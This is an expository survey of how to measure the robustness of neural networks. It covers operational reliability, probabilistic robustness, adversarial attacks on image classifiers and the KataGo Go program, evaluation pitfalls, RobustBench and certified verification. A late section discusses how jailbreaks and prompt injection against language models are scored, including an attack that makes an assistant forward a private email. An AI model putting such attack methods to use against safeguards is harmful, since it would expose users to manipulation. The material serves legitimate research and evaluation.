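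The number of cells is another obstacle. Dividing each of a CIFAR-10 picture's 3,072 components into 250 steps would produce more than 10^7000 cells. For images, the researchers instead used a network that compresses each picture into eight numbers for MNIST and 16 for CIFAR-10. They divided this smaller space into cells and tested only the most probable ones, 170,000 for MNIST and 23,000 for CIFAR-10. At 6.74 seconds per cell, the CIFAR-10 tests would take about 43 hours if run one after another.

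### Why the estimate and the test error disagree

The table compares ordinary test error with the results of the cell method, all in percent. The two synthetic datasets consist of points on a square.

| Data | Test error | Average over cells | Average weighted by profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens challenge | 1.80 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| Synthetic, sparse | 8.00 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Synthetic, dense | 0.79 | 0.47 | 0.52 |
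| MNIST | 2.35 | 10.66 | 3.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.53 | 23.81 | 23.44 |

The cell method's estimate is lower than the test error for points on a square and higher for images. Zhao and colleagues attribute the difference to robustness. On the square, the network errs mainly near the border between the two classes, and cells elsewhere contain hardly any mistakes. In the Siemens data, the points are also densest near the border, so weighting by the profile raises the figure from 0.30 to 0.49 percent. An image classifier can classify a picture correctly and still misclassify many slightly altered versions of it. The cell method counts these versions, which the test set omits.

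This explains the direction of the gaps, but their existence is worrying. If the data are a random sample from the operational profile, as the third assumption requires, the ordinary test error is a fair estimate of λ. The two figures should then differ only by chance, and a large difference suggests that one of the other assumptions has failed. For the square, a likely cause is the rule that lets the network label the empty cells, which hides errors. Smoothing the profile may also move some probability away from the border. For the images, the assumption that inputs are spread evenly within cells is doubtful. The researchers spread their test inputs over distances based on r, which is larger than the usual ε, and few cameras produce noise like that. The 23.4 percent for CIFAR-10 is probably closer to an error rate in heavy noise than to the rate a user would see.

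The stated precision may also be too high. Zhao and colleagues give an upper confidence bound of 0.4899 percent for the Siemens example, barely above the estimate. Their formula gives that bound only if the number they list as the variance is really the standard deviation. If it is the variance, the bound is about 0.88 percent. They leave out the variance for the image datasets.

They describe the model as preliminary. Its most useful product may be its list of what an engineer would have to know. They doubt that any other method reaches the same rigour with weaker assumptions. But all of this concerns inputs that arise by chance.

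### When someone chooses the input

The same group used the profile to decide which errors deserve attention. In *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021) define *operational adversarial examples* as those relatively likely to occur in future use. They cite a study of conventional software in which about a third of the bugs would have taken 5,000 years of normal running to appear, and argue that testers shouldn't spend their budget on such bugs. They propose starting from probable inputs, using gradients to search for natural-looking changes that cause errors, retraining the network on the examples found, and repeating the process until the network is reliable enough.

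A footnote in this work restricts "adversarial" to disturbances from natural environments and excludes attacks, because attackers' behaviour is hard to model as a distribution over inputs.

That restriction is reasonable for their purpose, but it leaves out what security engineers care about most. A bug that would appear once in 5,000 years of normal operation hardly affects reliability, but an attacker who knows about it can trigger it whenever they choose.

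Suppose that a network gets 1 percent of ordinary inputs wrong, that one input in 1,000 comes from an attacker, and that attacks succeed 90 percent of the time. The overall error rate is

0.999 × 1% + 0.001 × 90% = 1.09%

A user would hardly notice the difference between this error rate and 1 percent, yet an attacker nearly always succeeds. If attackers later send one in ten inputs, the error rate rises to 9.9 percent even though the network hasn't changed.

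An average can hide any rare problem, and engineers deal with that by setting separate limits for the failures that matter most. A changing operational profile is harder to deal with. Littlewood and colleagues observed in 1993 that an attacker drops methods that have failed and invents methods that neither side had imagined, so the probabilities shift as the attack goes on. They concluded that security will never have the fixed operational profile that reliability engineers can assume. The first success can also make the next ones easier, so breaches may come in clusters.

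They then question how much this matters. Nature also produces inputs that nobody anticipated, and to the owner a surprising attack looks much like a surprising accident. They treat probability as a person's degree of belief, and an owner can have beliefs about attackers as well as about weather. This makes a probability of attack meaningful, but it doesn't justify applying the calculation from the 30,000 tests to attacks, because that calculation relied on drawing the tests from the same source as the future inputs. Without such a sample, even a firm belief about attackers lacks the support that the tests provided.

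### Correct on most changes

An engineer can avoid having to predict all future inputs by taking a single input, choosing a distribution over changes to it, and measuring how often the network fails. Researchers call this narrower measure *probabilistic robustness*.

Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, define the measure as the probability that a network violates some stated property when the inputs come from a chosen distribution p:

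I = P<sub>X∼p</sub>[s(X) ≥ 0]

Here s is a score that reaches zero when the property fails. For a classifier, s could be the highest score among the wrong labels minus the right label's score. Proof methods only check whether I is exactly zero. Webb and colleagues argue that this is too crude for, say, a self-driving car's object classifier. They say the classifier will almost certainly be imperfect, so its maker needs to know how imperfect it is.

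I is often too small to estimate by plain sampling, so they adapt a method called *multi-level splitting*:

1. Draw many inputs from p and compute s for each.
2. Keep the tenth of them with the highest scores, which are the closest to failing.
3. Copy the survivors until there are as many as before, and move each copy around at random without letting its score fall below the level reached.
4. Repeat until the level reaches zero.

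Each round multiplies the running estimate by about one tenth, so estimating a probability of one in a million takes about six rounds. Webb and colleagues tested splitting on a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide, using 500 properties, of which 172 were already known to have violations. Plain sampling with 10 billion inputs found no violations for eight of these 172, while splitting found at least one for each and typically took about three seconds instead of three minutes.

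The method can measure extremely rare failures, with estimated probabilities as low as e<sup>−250</sup>, or about 10<sup>−109</sup>, in an experiment on MNIST. No system will ever encounter an event that rare by accident. But an attacker doesn't draw inputs from p, as Webb and colleagues concede. They write that where there is "an explicit and effective adversary", the distance to the nearest failure may matter more than how common failures are.

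Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, use the idea in training. They pick a tolerance ρ and count a network as wrong on x only if more than a share ρ of the permitted changes cause an error:

P<sub>δ</sub>[f<sub>θ</sub>(x + δ) ≠ y] > ρ

The argument for measuring adversarial robustness as reliability is that adversarial training gives up a lot of accuracy on ordinary inputs to handle a few rare changes to them, so a network allowed to fail on those changes should lose less. Robey and colleagues prove that in some high-dimensional settings a probabilistically robust classifier, which must be right on most changes but not all, can be as accurate on ordinary inputs as the best possible classifier, while an adversarially robust one cannot. On CIFAR-10, they report that their method beat every other method they compared by six percentage points when the goal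 was to be right on 99 percent of the changes within an L<sub>∞</sub> limit.

But 99 percent accuracy on noisy pictures gives little protection against an attacker. In the last section's example, a linear classifier that was right on 99 percent of noisy CIFAR-10 pictures still had an error more than 20 times closer to the original than a typical noisy picture. Even if the standard were an error rate of one in a million, the nearest error in that example would be less than a tenth as far from the original as a typical noisy picture.

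Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019), in *Robustness of Neural Networks*, justify their version of the measure by observing that real-world inputs come from non-adversarial distributions. That premise is reasonable for a weather sensor, but it doesn't address concerns about attacks because it assumes there is no attacker.

### Losing to an opponent who plays badly

Go is a good test of whether excellent average performance protects a system from deliberate attack. Go programs learn by playing against themselves, so they have faced a strong opponent from the start, and the best ones now play far better than any human. If good average performance ever made a system hard to exploit, we would expect to see it in Go.

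Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public. They trained an adversary program by having it play thousands of games against a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary could query KataGo's network for its response to any position, but could not see the network's parameters. In the games, it could only place stones or pass. The attacker's perturbation set therefore consists of the positions that legal moves can lead to, and is not defined by small distances.

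The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It was trained with 0.13 percent of the computation used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9 percent of games against KataGo's network playing without look-ahead search. The researchers then added a rule to stop KataGo from passing early and repeated the attack. The new adversary got KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then fail to protect it from capture. It won more than 97 percent of games against KataGo with enough search to be superhuman, and 72 percent when KataGo examined 10 million positions per move. It was trained with less than 14 percent of the computation used to train KataGo.

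Amateurs can beat both adversaries, which defeat KataGo only by exploiting its weaknesses. Human experts have learned the ring attack and used it, without help from a computer, to beat several superhuman programs. Before 2022, a tester who drew opponents at random from the world's Go players would have recorded almost no losses for KataGo, and the resulting reliability figure would have been correct for those opponents.

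Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. The first came from KataGo's developer, who had added positions from the ring attack to its training. The improved program never lost to the original adversary, but newly trained adversaries beat it, one of them with a new trick in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason. The second was nine rounds of alternately training an attacker and a defender. The final defender beat all the earlier adversaries from those rounds but lost to new ones.

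The researchers suspected that the vulnerability might come from KataGo's type of network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board. For the third defence, they trained a strong program on a different architecture, a vision transformer, but a ring attack beat it in 78 percent of games.

Most of the successful attacks were variants of the same ring. People find the variants equally easy to defend against, but the programs did not generalise from one to the next. Go differs from road signs in many ways, and the adversaries had to play a great many games against a copy of the program, which not every attacker could do. The defences also helped somewhat, since some attacks that worked against a defender with little search mostly failed when it searched more. Still, these results are a strong reason not to infer resistance to new attacks from a record against old ones.

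### Effort in place of time

If the frequency of attacks is so unstable, one might take it out of the measure. Littlewood and colleagues proposed doing this by replacing time with the attacker's *effort*. A system that nobody attacks can run for decades without a breach, so the time to the next breach may mostly reflect how busy attackers are. Effort includes money, hours and skill, and it can include time spent studying a different copy of the system. If E is the effort needed for the next breach, the *security function* is

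R(e) = P[E > e]

which is the probability that the system withstands an attack on which someone spends e.

Suppose each day of work gives an attacker a 2 percent chance of success. The system then has a 0.98<sup>30</sup>, or about 55 percent, chance of withstanding 30 days of work, and an attacker needs 50 days on average. An owner who knows what the system protects could compare the cost of 50 days of skilled labour with the attacker's likely profit.

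The assumption that the chance stays constant at 2 percent comes from reliability engineering, where it is often realistic. Littlewood and colleagues doubt that it holds for attacks. Attackers probably try their most promising ideas first, so their chance of success per day should fall as they continue. They also learn from failure, which should raise it. The two effects might cancel out, but in 1993 nobody had the data to tell whether they do.

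A constant rate also implies that 1,000 people who each spend a day on an attack are as dangerous as one person who spends 1,000 days, which the researchers question too. R(e) might never fall to zero if some systems could withstand unlimited effort. The attacker and the owner can assign different values to R(e) without either being mistaken, because the attacker knows what attacks are coming and the owner knows more about the system.

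*On measurement of operational security* (Brocklehurst, Littlewood and colleagues, 1994) describes a pilot experiment to find out whether data on security could be collected by having cooperative attackers attack a real system and recording what they did. Progress after that was slow. Vilhelm Verendel's *Quantified Security Is a Weak Hypothesis* (2009), a survey of work published between 1981 and 2008, concluded that it was still unclear whether most methods for quantifying security were valid. Few researchers had checked the methods against data from systems in operation, and many had borrowed assumptions from other fields without evidence that they hold for attackers.

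Neural networks remove one of these difficulties, because a researcher can attack a copy of the model as often as the budget allows and add up the computation used. Tseng and colleagues include this measure in their definition of robustness. They say a Go program should not make losing blunders that a human would avoid, that training an adversary to beat it should take a lot of computation, and, more speculatively, that it should be able to overcome its weaknesses when given more time per move. The table shows the computation needed to train an adversary to beat each of KataGo and two defended versions. "Search" is the number of positions the attacked program examines per move.

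| Program under attack | Search | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's computation, as a share of the program's |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo before the defences | 4,096 | 97% | Under 14% |
| KataGo trained on ring positions (December 2023) | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| Defender after nine rounds | 512 | 81% | Under 5% |
| Defender after nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |

The rows are not directly comparable, because the defended programs used different amounts of search and each had its own extra training. The last two rows show why one number isn't enough. The low-compute attack on the nine-round defender won 81 percent of games at 512 positions per move, but at 4,096 its win rate had levelled off at 4 percent after about 1,400 GPU-days of compute. An attacker needed far more compute to win against deeper search.

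These figures measure effort in the sense that Littlewood and colleagues wanted, and an owner could use them, with two reservations. Each figure is the computation that one attack method used, so it is an upper limit on what a clever attacker needs, whereas an owner would like a lower limit. The figures also cover only the first discovery of an attack. Once the ring attack was public, a human expert could learn it and play it by hand, with almost no computation. Littlewood and colleagues faced the same problem in their 1993 proposal, and they restricted E to the first breach that exploits a given vulnerability.

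The effort needed to attack classifiers is less well documented, because most papers measure it by counting queries. Apruzzese and colleagues pointed out that query counts leave out the attacker's time and skill.

### Claims about a stated attacker

There remains the option of keeping the probability and giving up the single figure. An engineer can report the error rate on ordinary inputs, the success rate of attackers with stated knowledge, abilities and effort, and leave the share of attacked inputs to whoever uses the system. In the earlier example, the report would be "1 percent" and "90 percent", and a user could work out the rest:

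| Share of inputs attacked | Overall error |
|---|---|
| None | 1.00% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.09% |
| 1 in 10 | 9.90% |
| All | 90.00% |

Littlewood and colleagues preferred to treat security as a system's ability to resist a specified effort, which they thought more natural than averaging over all the efforts that attackers might make. Every reliability figure likewise depends on stated conditions. A pump's failure rate, for example, holds for a certain temperature and pressure, and it is still accepted as a measure of reliability even though it leaves out how often the customer will exceed them.

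Robust accuracy can be read as a claim of this kind, with the threat model in place of the temperature and pressure, but the evidence for it is different. Someone who tests pumps at the stated temperature is sampling from the conditions the claim covers. A threat model covers every attack that fits its description, but a tester can run only the attacks that somebody has thought of. The nine-round Go defender had an excellent record against earlier adversaries, and a tester could have narrowed the confidence interval around that record as far as desired by playing more games against them. Those games would not have lowered the 81 percent win rate of an adversary that didn't yet exist. The tester's 90 percent is therefore a lower bound on what attackers of that type can achieve, and it rises whenever someone finds a better attack.

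The share of inputs that are attacked also depends more on the attack success rate than the table suggests. Unlike snowfall, attacks tend to become more frequent when they succeed, because attackers target systems they can fool and tell each other what works. Multiplying last year's share by a newly discovered success rate will therefore probably underestimate next year's errors.

How serious these problems are depends on how quickly attackers adapt. Spam and phishing are plentiful, and much of the phishing that evades detectors uses old tricks, so an operator can get a usable estimate of next week's error rate by labeling a sample of last week's messages. Littlewood and colleagues advised starting with systems of modest security for a similar reason, because only those would be breached often enough to study. For such systems, resistance to current attacks can be measured much as reliability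 is, as long as someone keeps taking new samples. A road-sign classifier that nobody has yet attacked provides no such data, so its maker has to rely on what testers can find or on proofs about every input in the perturbation set.

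## What testing by attack shows

Testers look for a network's errors by attacking it. They run a search such as projected gradient descent on every test picture and report the robust accuracy, the share of pictures the network still gets right. If the search finds an x′ in S(x) that the network gets wrong, the network is not robust at x, and anyone can confirm this by running the network on x′. If the search finds nothing, either no such x′ exists or the search missed it.

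Let R be the true robust accuracy, meaning the share of test pictures for which S(x) contains no error at all. Let R<sub>A</sub> be the share that survive every attack in some collection A. Then

R ≤ R<sub>A</sub>

so a measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true one. Ordinary accuracy is the loosest bound of this kind, since it comes from an "attacker" who leaves every picture alone. Adding an attack to A can lower R<sub>A</sub> but never raise it.

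To get the tightest bound, a tester has to combine the attacks picture by picture, as *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* recommends. Suppose one attack fools a network on 40 of 100 pictures and another on 45, with 25 in common. The stronger attack alone would give a figure of 55 percent. But at least one attack succeeds on 60 of the pictures, so R<sub>A</sub> is 40 percent.

### Why failed attacks do not add up

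An attack that takes 1,000 steps from each of 30 starting points tries 30,000 altered versions of a picture. Unlike the 30,000 random tests in the previous section, these attempts don't support a claim about the failure rate, because they are not a random sample of future inputs. They all come from one procedure, most of them depend on the one before, and a later attacker may use a different procedure.

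A statistical margin of error can account for the choice of test pictures. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test pictures, so a robust accuracy of 74 percent has a margin of about 0.9 points either way at 95 percent confidence. This margin doesn't include the error from weak attacks, which have inflated published figures by as much as 50 points.

### Defences that hid their gradients

A gradient attack works only if the gradient points towards an error. *Obfuscated Gradients*, by Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, examined nine defences accepted for the 2018 meeting of ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine were said to withstand attackers with full access to the model, and none came with a proof. Seven seemed strong because they disrupted the search for errors without removing the errors. New attacks defeated six of those seven completely and one partially.

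One of the seven, thermometer encoding, replaced the brightness of each pixel with a row of ones and zeros. With ten digits, a brightness of 0.66 became six ones followed by four zeros. A slight change in brightness usually doesn't change the row, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. The designers combined the encoding with adversarial training and reported 80 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 against changes of up to 0.031 per pixel.

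Athalye and colleagues ran the network as designed to get its predictions, but replaced the encoding's sudden jumps with a smooth ramp when they computed the gradient. The resulting gradients were slightly wrong but accurate enough to guide the attack, and accuracy fell to 30 percent. Adversarial training without the encoding kept accuracy at about 50 percent. The encoding had therefore made the network weaker, apparently because the designers had trained it against an attack that was poor at finding errors.

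Another defence resized and padded each picture at random before classifying it, so the gradient changed every time. Its designers had called an attack that accounted for many more of these random choices computationally "impossible", but averaging the gradient over the choices cut accuracy from 32.8 percent to zero.

The two defences that did not hide their gradients were forms of adversarial training, and Athalye and colleagues could not reduce the accuracy of either below what its designers had claimed.

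### Thirteen more defences

Designers responded by testing their defences with adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that almost none did so in 2017, a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues then chose 13 recent defences from three leading conferences and got past every one, using only techniques that were already well known.

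Tramèr and colleagues chose the 13 defences to illustrate different ideas and left out any that they expected to fail in the same way as one already on the list, so the result is not a failure rate for the whole field. But they reported on every defence they had initially selected, and most of the designers had made a real attempt at an adaptive attack.

Even a careful evaluation can go wrong. One defence paired an ordinary classifier with a detector for each class, and rejected a picture if the detector for the predicted class gave it a low score. Tramèr and colleagues thought at first that this defence would withstand attack. The designers' own attack first fooled the classifier, then raised the score of whichever wrong-class detector was highest. If the classifier had predicted "cat" but the "truck" detector scored highest, the attack used its limited pixel changes on a detector that didn't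 affect whether the picture was rejected. Tramèr and colleagues instead chose one wrong class at a time, pushed the classifier towards it, and then raised the score of that class's detector. Their attack reduced robust accuracy from 30 to 11 percent.

In another case, the designers wrote their own version of projected gradient descent and left out the step that takes the sign of the gradient. Tramèr and colleagues noticed because two loss functions that usually give similar results had success rates of 8.5 and 32 percent.

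Tramèr and colleagues also had to decide when to stop. For the defence with detectors, they doubted that a better attack would lower the figures much further, because both the defence and their attack were simple, and doubling the steps and adding restarts gained only one more percentage point. These are good reasons, but they depend on judgement, and Tramèr and colleagues accept that without a proof such an evaluation "will ultimately always be empirical".

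### What a sound evaluation needs

Athalye and colleagues want designers to state a threat model and a specific claim, such as 90 percent accuracy against an attacker with full access who can change each pixel by at most 0.031. They reject limits on the attacker's computing time, since a defence that makes an attack take ten seconds instead of one is no more robust. It would be slightly more secure by the effort measure of Littlewood and colleagues, but nine extra seconds of computing add almost nothing to an attacker's effort.

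The adaptive attack should come after the designers have finalised every detail of the defence. If they change the defence in response to the attack, they need a new attack, for the same reason that developers should not tune a network on its test data.

Testers also have to check that the attack itself works. Athalye and colleagues list five symptoms of a search that has failed:

- A one-step attack succeeds more often than a repeated one.
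- An attacker without access to the model does better than one with full access.
- The attack sometimes fails even when it may change the picture without limit.
- Random guessing finds errors that the gradient search misses.
- Allowing larger changes does not raise the success rate.

The designers' own results for thermometer encoding showed the second symptom. Adversarial examples made for another network cut accuracy to 67 percent, while the white-box attack, which was supposed to be stronger, cut it only to 80 percent.

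Researchers later began to treat the absence of all five symptoms as evidence that a defence was sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, object that the list does not cover every case, particularly among defences that add random noise inside the network. Any of the symptoms is good evidence that the attack is failing, but their absence does not show that it is working, just as a failed attack does not show that a defence is sound.

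### The same attack in two libraries

Most testers download their attacks from public software libraries. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) describe AttackBench, a system for testing such attacks. They ran 102 attacks on nine networks for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, giving each attack the same number of queries. For each network, they plotted accuracy against the size of the permitted change, with one curve for each attack and another for the best result any attack achieved at each size. An attack's *optimality* measures how close its curve is to the best one, and is 100 percent when the two coincide.

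Only a handful of attacks did consistently well, including APGD, a version of projected gradient descent that adjusts its own step size. On CIFAR-10, APGD had an optimality of 90.9 percent in one library but 26 percent in another. Cinà and colleagues attribute such gaps to small details, such as the number of restarts or the choice of loss function. Some other attacks crashed under certain conditions.

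A company could therefore choose a well-regarded attack, run it honestly and still report a robust accuracy that is much too high. AttackBench helps users choose a better implementation, but it scores attacks only relative to the others in its collection. An optimality of 100 percent means that no other attack in the collection did better, and all of them may have missed the same errors.

### AutoAttack and RobustBench

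Tramèr and colleagues argue that adaptive attacks can't be automated, because each one has to be designed for the defence it targets. This makes careful evaluations slow and hard to compare. AutoAttack is a compromise that uses a fixed set of four attacks and needs no tuning. The set includes versions of APGD, as well as Square, which makes random changes to the input and uses no gradient.

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) made AutoAttack the basis of a public ranking of defences. To keep a fixed test meaningful, it excludes networks whose gradients are generally zero, networks that behave randomly, and those that run an optimisation loop for each input. These exclusions roughly match the ways of hiding gradients that Athalye and colleagues had found. RobustBench also invites adaptive attacks from outsiders and lists the lowest accuracy anyone has reported for each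 network.

In April 2026, a network from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) ranked first for CIFAR-10 on RobustBench. The table compares it with some other RobustBench entries, in percent. The attacker may change each pixel by up to 8/255 (about 0.031) of its range. MeanSparse is a step that developers add to a trained network to suppress small variations in its internal signals.

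| Network | Clean accuracy | Under AutoAttack | Under the best known attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.78 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Mądry and colleagues | 87.14 | 44.04 | 44.04 |
| Fourth-placed network, from 2023 | 93.27 | 71.07 | 71.07 |
| The same with MeanSparse | 93.24 | 72.08 | 68.94 |
| Bartoldson and colleagues | 93.68 | 73.71 | 73.71 |
| The same with MeanSparse | 93.60 | 75.28 | 73.10 |

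Measured by AutoAttack alone, MeanSparse improves both networks and would take first place in the table. Under an adaptive attack, which uses the same kind of gradient substitution that defeated thermometer encoding, both networks do worse with MeanSparse than without it. A fixed test can therefore get even the order of two defences wrong.

The score of the network from Mądry's group has changed much less, from 46 percent in the original paper to 44 percent now, despite years of attempts by other researchers to lower it. Those attempts make the score better supported than that of a new defence, though they don't prove that 44 percent is the true value. At the bottom of the ranking, four published defences score less than 2 percent.

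The ranking gives a proven lower bound on robust accuracy for only one entry. That entry's accuracy under AutoAttack is 32.64 percent, which is an upper bound, and the proof guarantees at least 32.24 percent, so its true robust accuracy is known to within half a percentage point. But its clean accuracy is only 44.73 percent.

The leading scores have hardly changed since 2024. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still lists the network from Bartoldson and colleagues as first in June 2026, and the 98 robust models that *VanillaBench* (2026) counts for this threat model date from 2018 to 2024. On CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, the top network in RobustBench has an accuracy of 75.22 percent on clean images and 42.66 percent under attack. The best networks lose little clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, but an attacker who changes each pixel by about 3 percent can still cause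 an error on one picture in four.

### How far scale could raise the scores

Bartoldson and colleagues wanted to know whether larger networks and more data would close the gap. They adversarially trained networks of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, on between 5 million and 100 million computer-generated pictures. They then fitted formulas to the results. With N for the number of parameters and D for the number of pictures, the loss under attack for training pictures of perfect quality is roughly

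L = A/N<sup>α</sup> + B/D<sup>β</sup> + E

where A, B, α, β and E are constants estimated from the experiments. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow. E stays, however much anyone spends, and it corresponds to a robust accuracy of about 90 percent.

According to the formulas, the previous record holder was too large for the amount of data it was trained on. A network less than a third of its size, trained with the same computation on more pictures, beat it by about one point. But getting close to the 90 percent limit would take about 10<sup>30</sup> arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best chips available in 2024. The leading network took a little over 10<sup>21</sup> operations. The estimate is fragile because it extrapolates across almost nine powers of ten, and it assumes one family of networks and one training method. Bartoldson and colleagues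 conclude that progress will have to come from better methods, since more computation alone is impractical.

They also asked why the limit would be below 100 percent. Three members of the team and GPT-4 tried to label the 2,629 altered pictures that had fooled the leading network. They judged 727 of the pictures invalid because these no longer clearly showed the object named by their labels. In 39 percent of the invalid pictures, most of the people gave the same wrong answer as the network, because the attack had turned the picture into a passable image of something else.

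If people classified all the other test pictures correctly, their average accuracy on the attacked set would be 90.46 percent, very close to the predicted limit for networks. The match is suggestive, but the human figure is based on three raters from the research team and on pictures altered to fool one particular network. An attack on a different network would produce different pictures.

Measured robust accuracy is an upper bound if "correct" means matching the original label, as in the standard definition. If it means matching what a person would now call the altered picture, some of the errors counted on the invalid pictures are not errors, and the measured figure may be too low. Excluding the 727 pictures raises the leading network's score from 73.71 to 79.49 percent. That figure could be too high, because the attack saved only one altered version of each picture, and another version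 that people can still read might also fool the network.

Zimmerli and colleagues found that larger models fail less often, but their tests did not search for each model's errors, so the trend is weak evidence about the worst case. Their formula reaches zero failures at about 35 billion parameters, a size that many language models already exceed, so it cannot hold that far. The formula from Bartoldson and colleagues does allow for errors that no amount of scale removes.

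### Scoring attacks on language models

A computer can compare two labels to tell whether an attack on an image classifier has succeeded. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that adversarial problems are less clearly defined, harder to solve and harder to evaluate with language models. It warns that another decade of research on these problems may bring little meaningful progress.

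A jailbreak test has no true label y. A model can refuse a harmful request in many ways, and it can also appear to comply while giving instructions that don't work, so someone has to judge whether each answer is harmful. Because there are too many answers for people to read, testers often use another language model to judge them.

The judge's mistakes matter more as the attack gets stronger. Suppose a judge wrongly labels 5 percent of harmless answers as harmful, and an attacker tries 100 prompts for each forbidden request. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one false success is 1 − 0.95<sup>100</sup>, or 99.4 percent, so a model that never gave a harmful answer would appear to fail on almost every request. Someone therefore has to read the reported jailbreaks before they count as evidence, whereas testers can rely on the successes of attacks that use pictures.

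Prompt injection can be easier to score. If the attacker wants an assistant to forward a private email, the tester only has to check whether the email went out.

Failed attacks on language models are also weaker evidence than failed attacks on image models. A user can type anything, so the search can't be confined to a small distance ε. Text changes by a whole word or symbol at a time, which makes the gradient less accurate for guiding the search than it is with pixels. People who write prompts by hand often succeed where automated searches fail. The company that runs a model may also change it without notice, and then nobody can repeat the test.

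Many evaluations avoid these difficulties by using a fixed list of known attacks, which has the same flaw as testing the Go defender only against its earlier opponents. Attacks in a study presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2026 defeated most of 12 published defences that had looked strong under fixed tests. A fixed list is still useful for comparing one version of a model with the next, because an old prompt that starts working again reveals a real weakness.

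## What a mathematical proof of robustness shows

A proof of robustness covers every input in S(x), including those that no attack has tried. A *certificate* is a proof that a model's output cannot change within a stated distance of a given input. *Certified accuracy*, C, is the share of test pictures that the model classifies correctly and that have a certificate out to the chosen distance. It is a lower bound on the true robust accuracy R, just as accuracy under attack is an upper bound:

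C ≤ R ≤ R<sub>A</sub>

The gap between C and R<sub>A</sub> consists of pictures for which both the attack and the proof failed.

### A network as a set of constraints

Most of the arithmetic in a network is linear, and computers solve linear constraints easily. The difficulty comes from the nonlinear units between the linear steps, most commonly the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise.

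A network with one input x and two ReLUs is enough to show how a proof works:

h<sub>1</sub> = max(0, x)

h<sub>2</sub> = max(0, −x)

y = h<sub>1</sub> + h<sub>2</sub>

Suppose the label is A if y is below 0.5 and B otherwise. At x = 0.1, y is 0.1, so the label is A. Certifying that label against changes of up to 0.3 means showing that no x between −0.2 and 0.4 gives B. An *exact* verifier looks for a counterexample. It adds the constraints −0.2 ≤ x ≤ 0.4 and y ≥ 0.5 to the three equations and checks whether any numbers satisfy all of them.

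Each ReLU is either active, passing its input on, or inactive, returning zero. Once the verifier fixes which units are active, every constraint is linear:

- If only h<sub>1</sub> is active, x is between 0 and 0.4 and y = x, so y is at most 0.4.
- If only h<sub>2</sub> is active, x is between −0.2 and 0 and y = −x, so y is at most 0.2.
- If both are active or both are inactive, x must be 0, so y is 0.

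Because y does not reach 0.5 in any of the cases, there is no counterexample and the label is certified. A solution to any of the cases would have been an adversarial example.

Each ReLU is either active or inactive, so a network with n ReLUs has up to 2<sup>n</sup> cases. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, showed that verifying properties of these networks is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for every network. Their own method avoids most of the cases in practice. It extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear constraints, by treating each ReLU's input and output as separate variables. The algorithm lets these variables temporarily violate the ReLU function and repairs the violations one at a time. It only occasionally has to split a ReLU into its two cases.

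Katz and colleagues tested the method on 45 networks from an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The networks take five numbers describing the positions and courses of two aircraft and output advice on whether to turn. Each network has 300 ReLUs, which gives up to about 10<sup>90</sup> cases. Earlier tools had managed only 10 to 20 hidden units. They proved, for example, that a network always outputs "clear of conflict" if the other aircraft is far enough away, and never does so if the other aircraft is close and on a collision course.

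These proofs are unusually informative because the property being proved specifies the right answer for a whole range of situations. No such specification exists for images, so a verifier can check only that the label stays the same for inputs close to a particular image.

The original runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. Verifiers have since become much faster. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that three of 13 tools settled all 186 standard properties of these aircraft networks, with a limit of 116 seconds per property. The tools proved 139 of the properties and found counterexamples to the other 47.

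### Pushing an interval through the network

*Bound propagation* needs less computation because it doesn't consider the cases separately. It computes the range of values each unit could take, one layer at a time. In the two-unit network, x lies between −0.2 and 0.4, so h<sub>1</sub> lies between 0 and 0.4. The input to the other unit, −x, lies between −0.4 and 0.2, so h<sub>2</sub> lies between 0 and 0.2. Adding the two ranges puts y between 0 and 0.6.

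Since 0.6 is above 0.5, the method can't certify the label, although the exact verifier just did. The bound is too loose because it adds the largest h<sub>1</sub> to the largest h<sub>2</sub>, and no single x produces both. Bound propagation is therefore *conservative*. It never certifies a label that could change, but it may fail to certify a label that couldn't change. In a deep network, the looseness builds up from layer to layer.

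One remedy is to split the range of x at zero and run the calculation on each half. This gives upper limits of 0.2 and 0.4 for y, which are low enough to prove the label. Another remedy is to bound each unit with a straight line instead of a fixed number, which keeps track of how the unit depends on x. Between −0.2 and 0.4, h<sub>1</sub> is never above (2x + 0.4)/3 and h<sub>2</sub> is never above (0.4 − x)/3. These two bounds add up to (x + 0.8)/3, which is at most 0.4, so this proves the label without splitting. The best tools in the 2026 competition combined both methods, computing linear bounds on graphics processors and splitting wherever the bounds were too loose.

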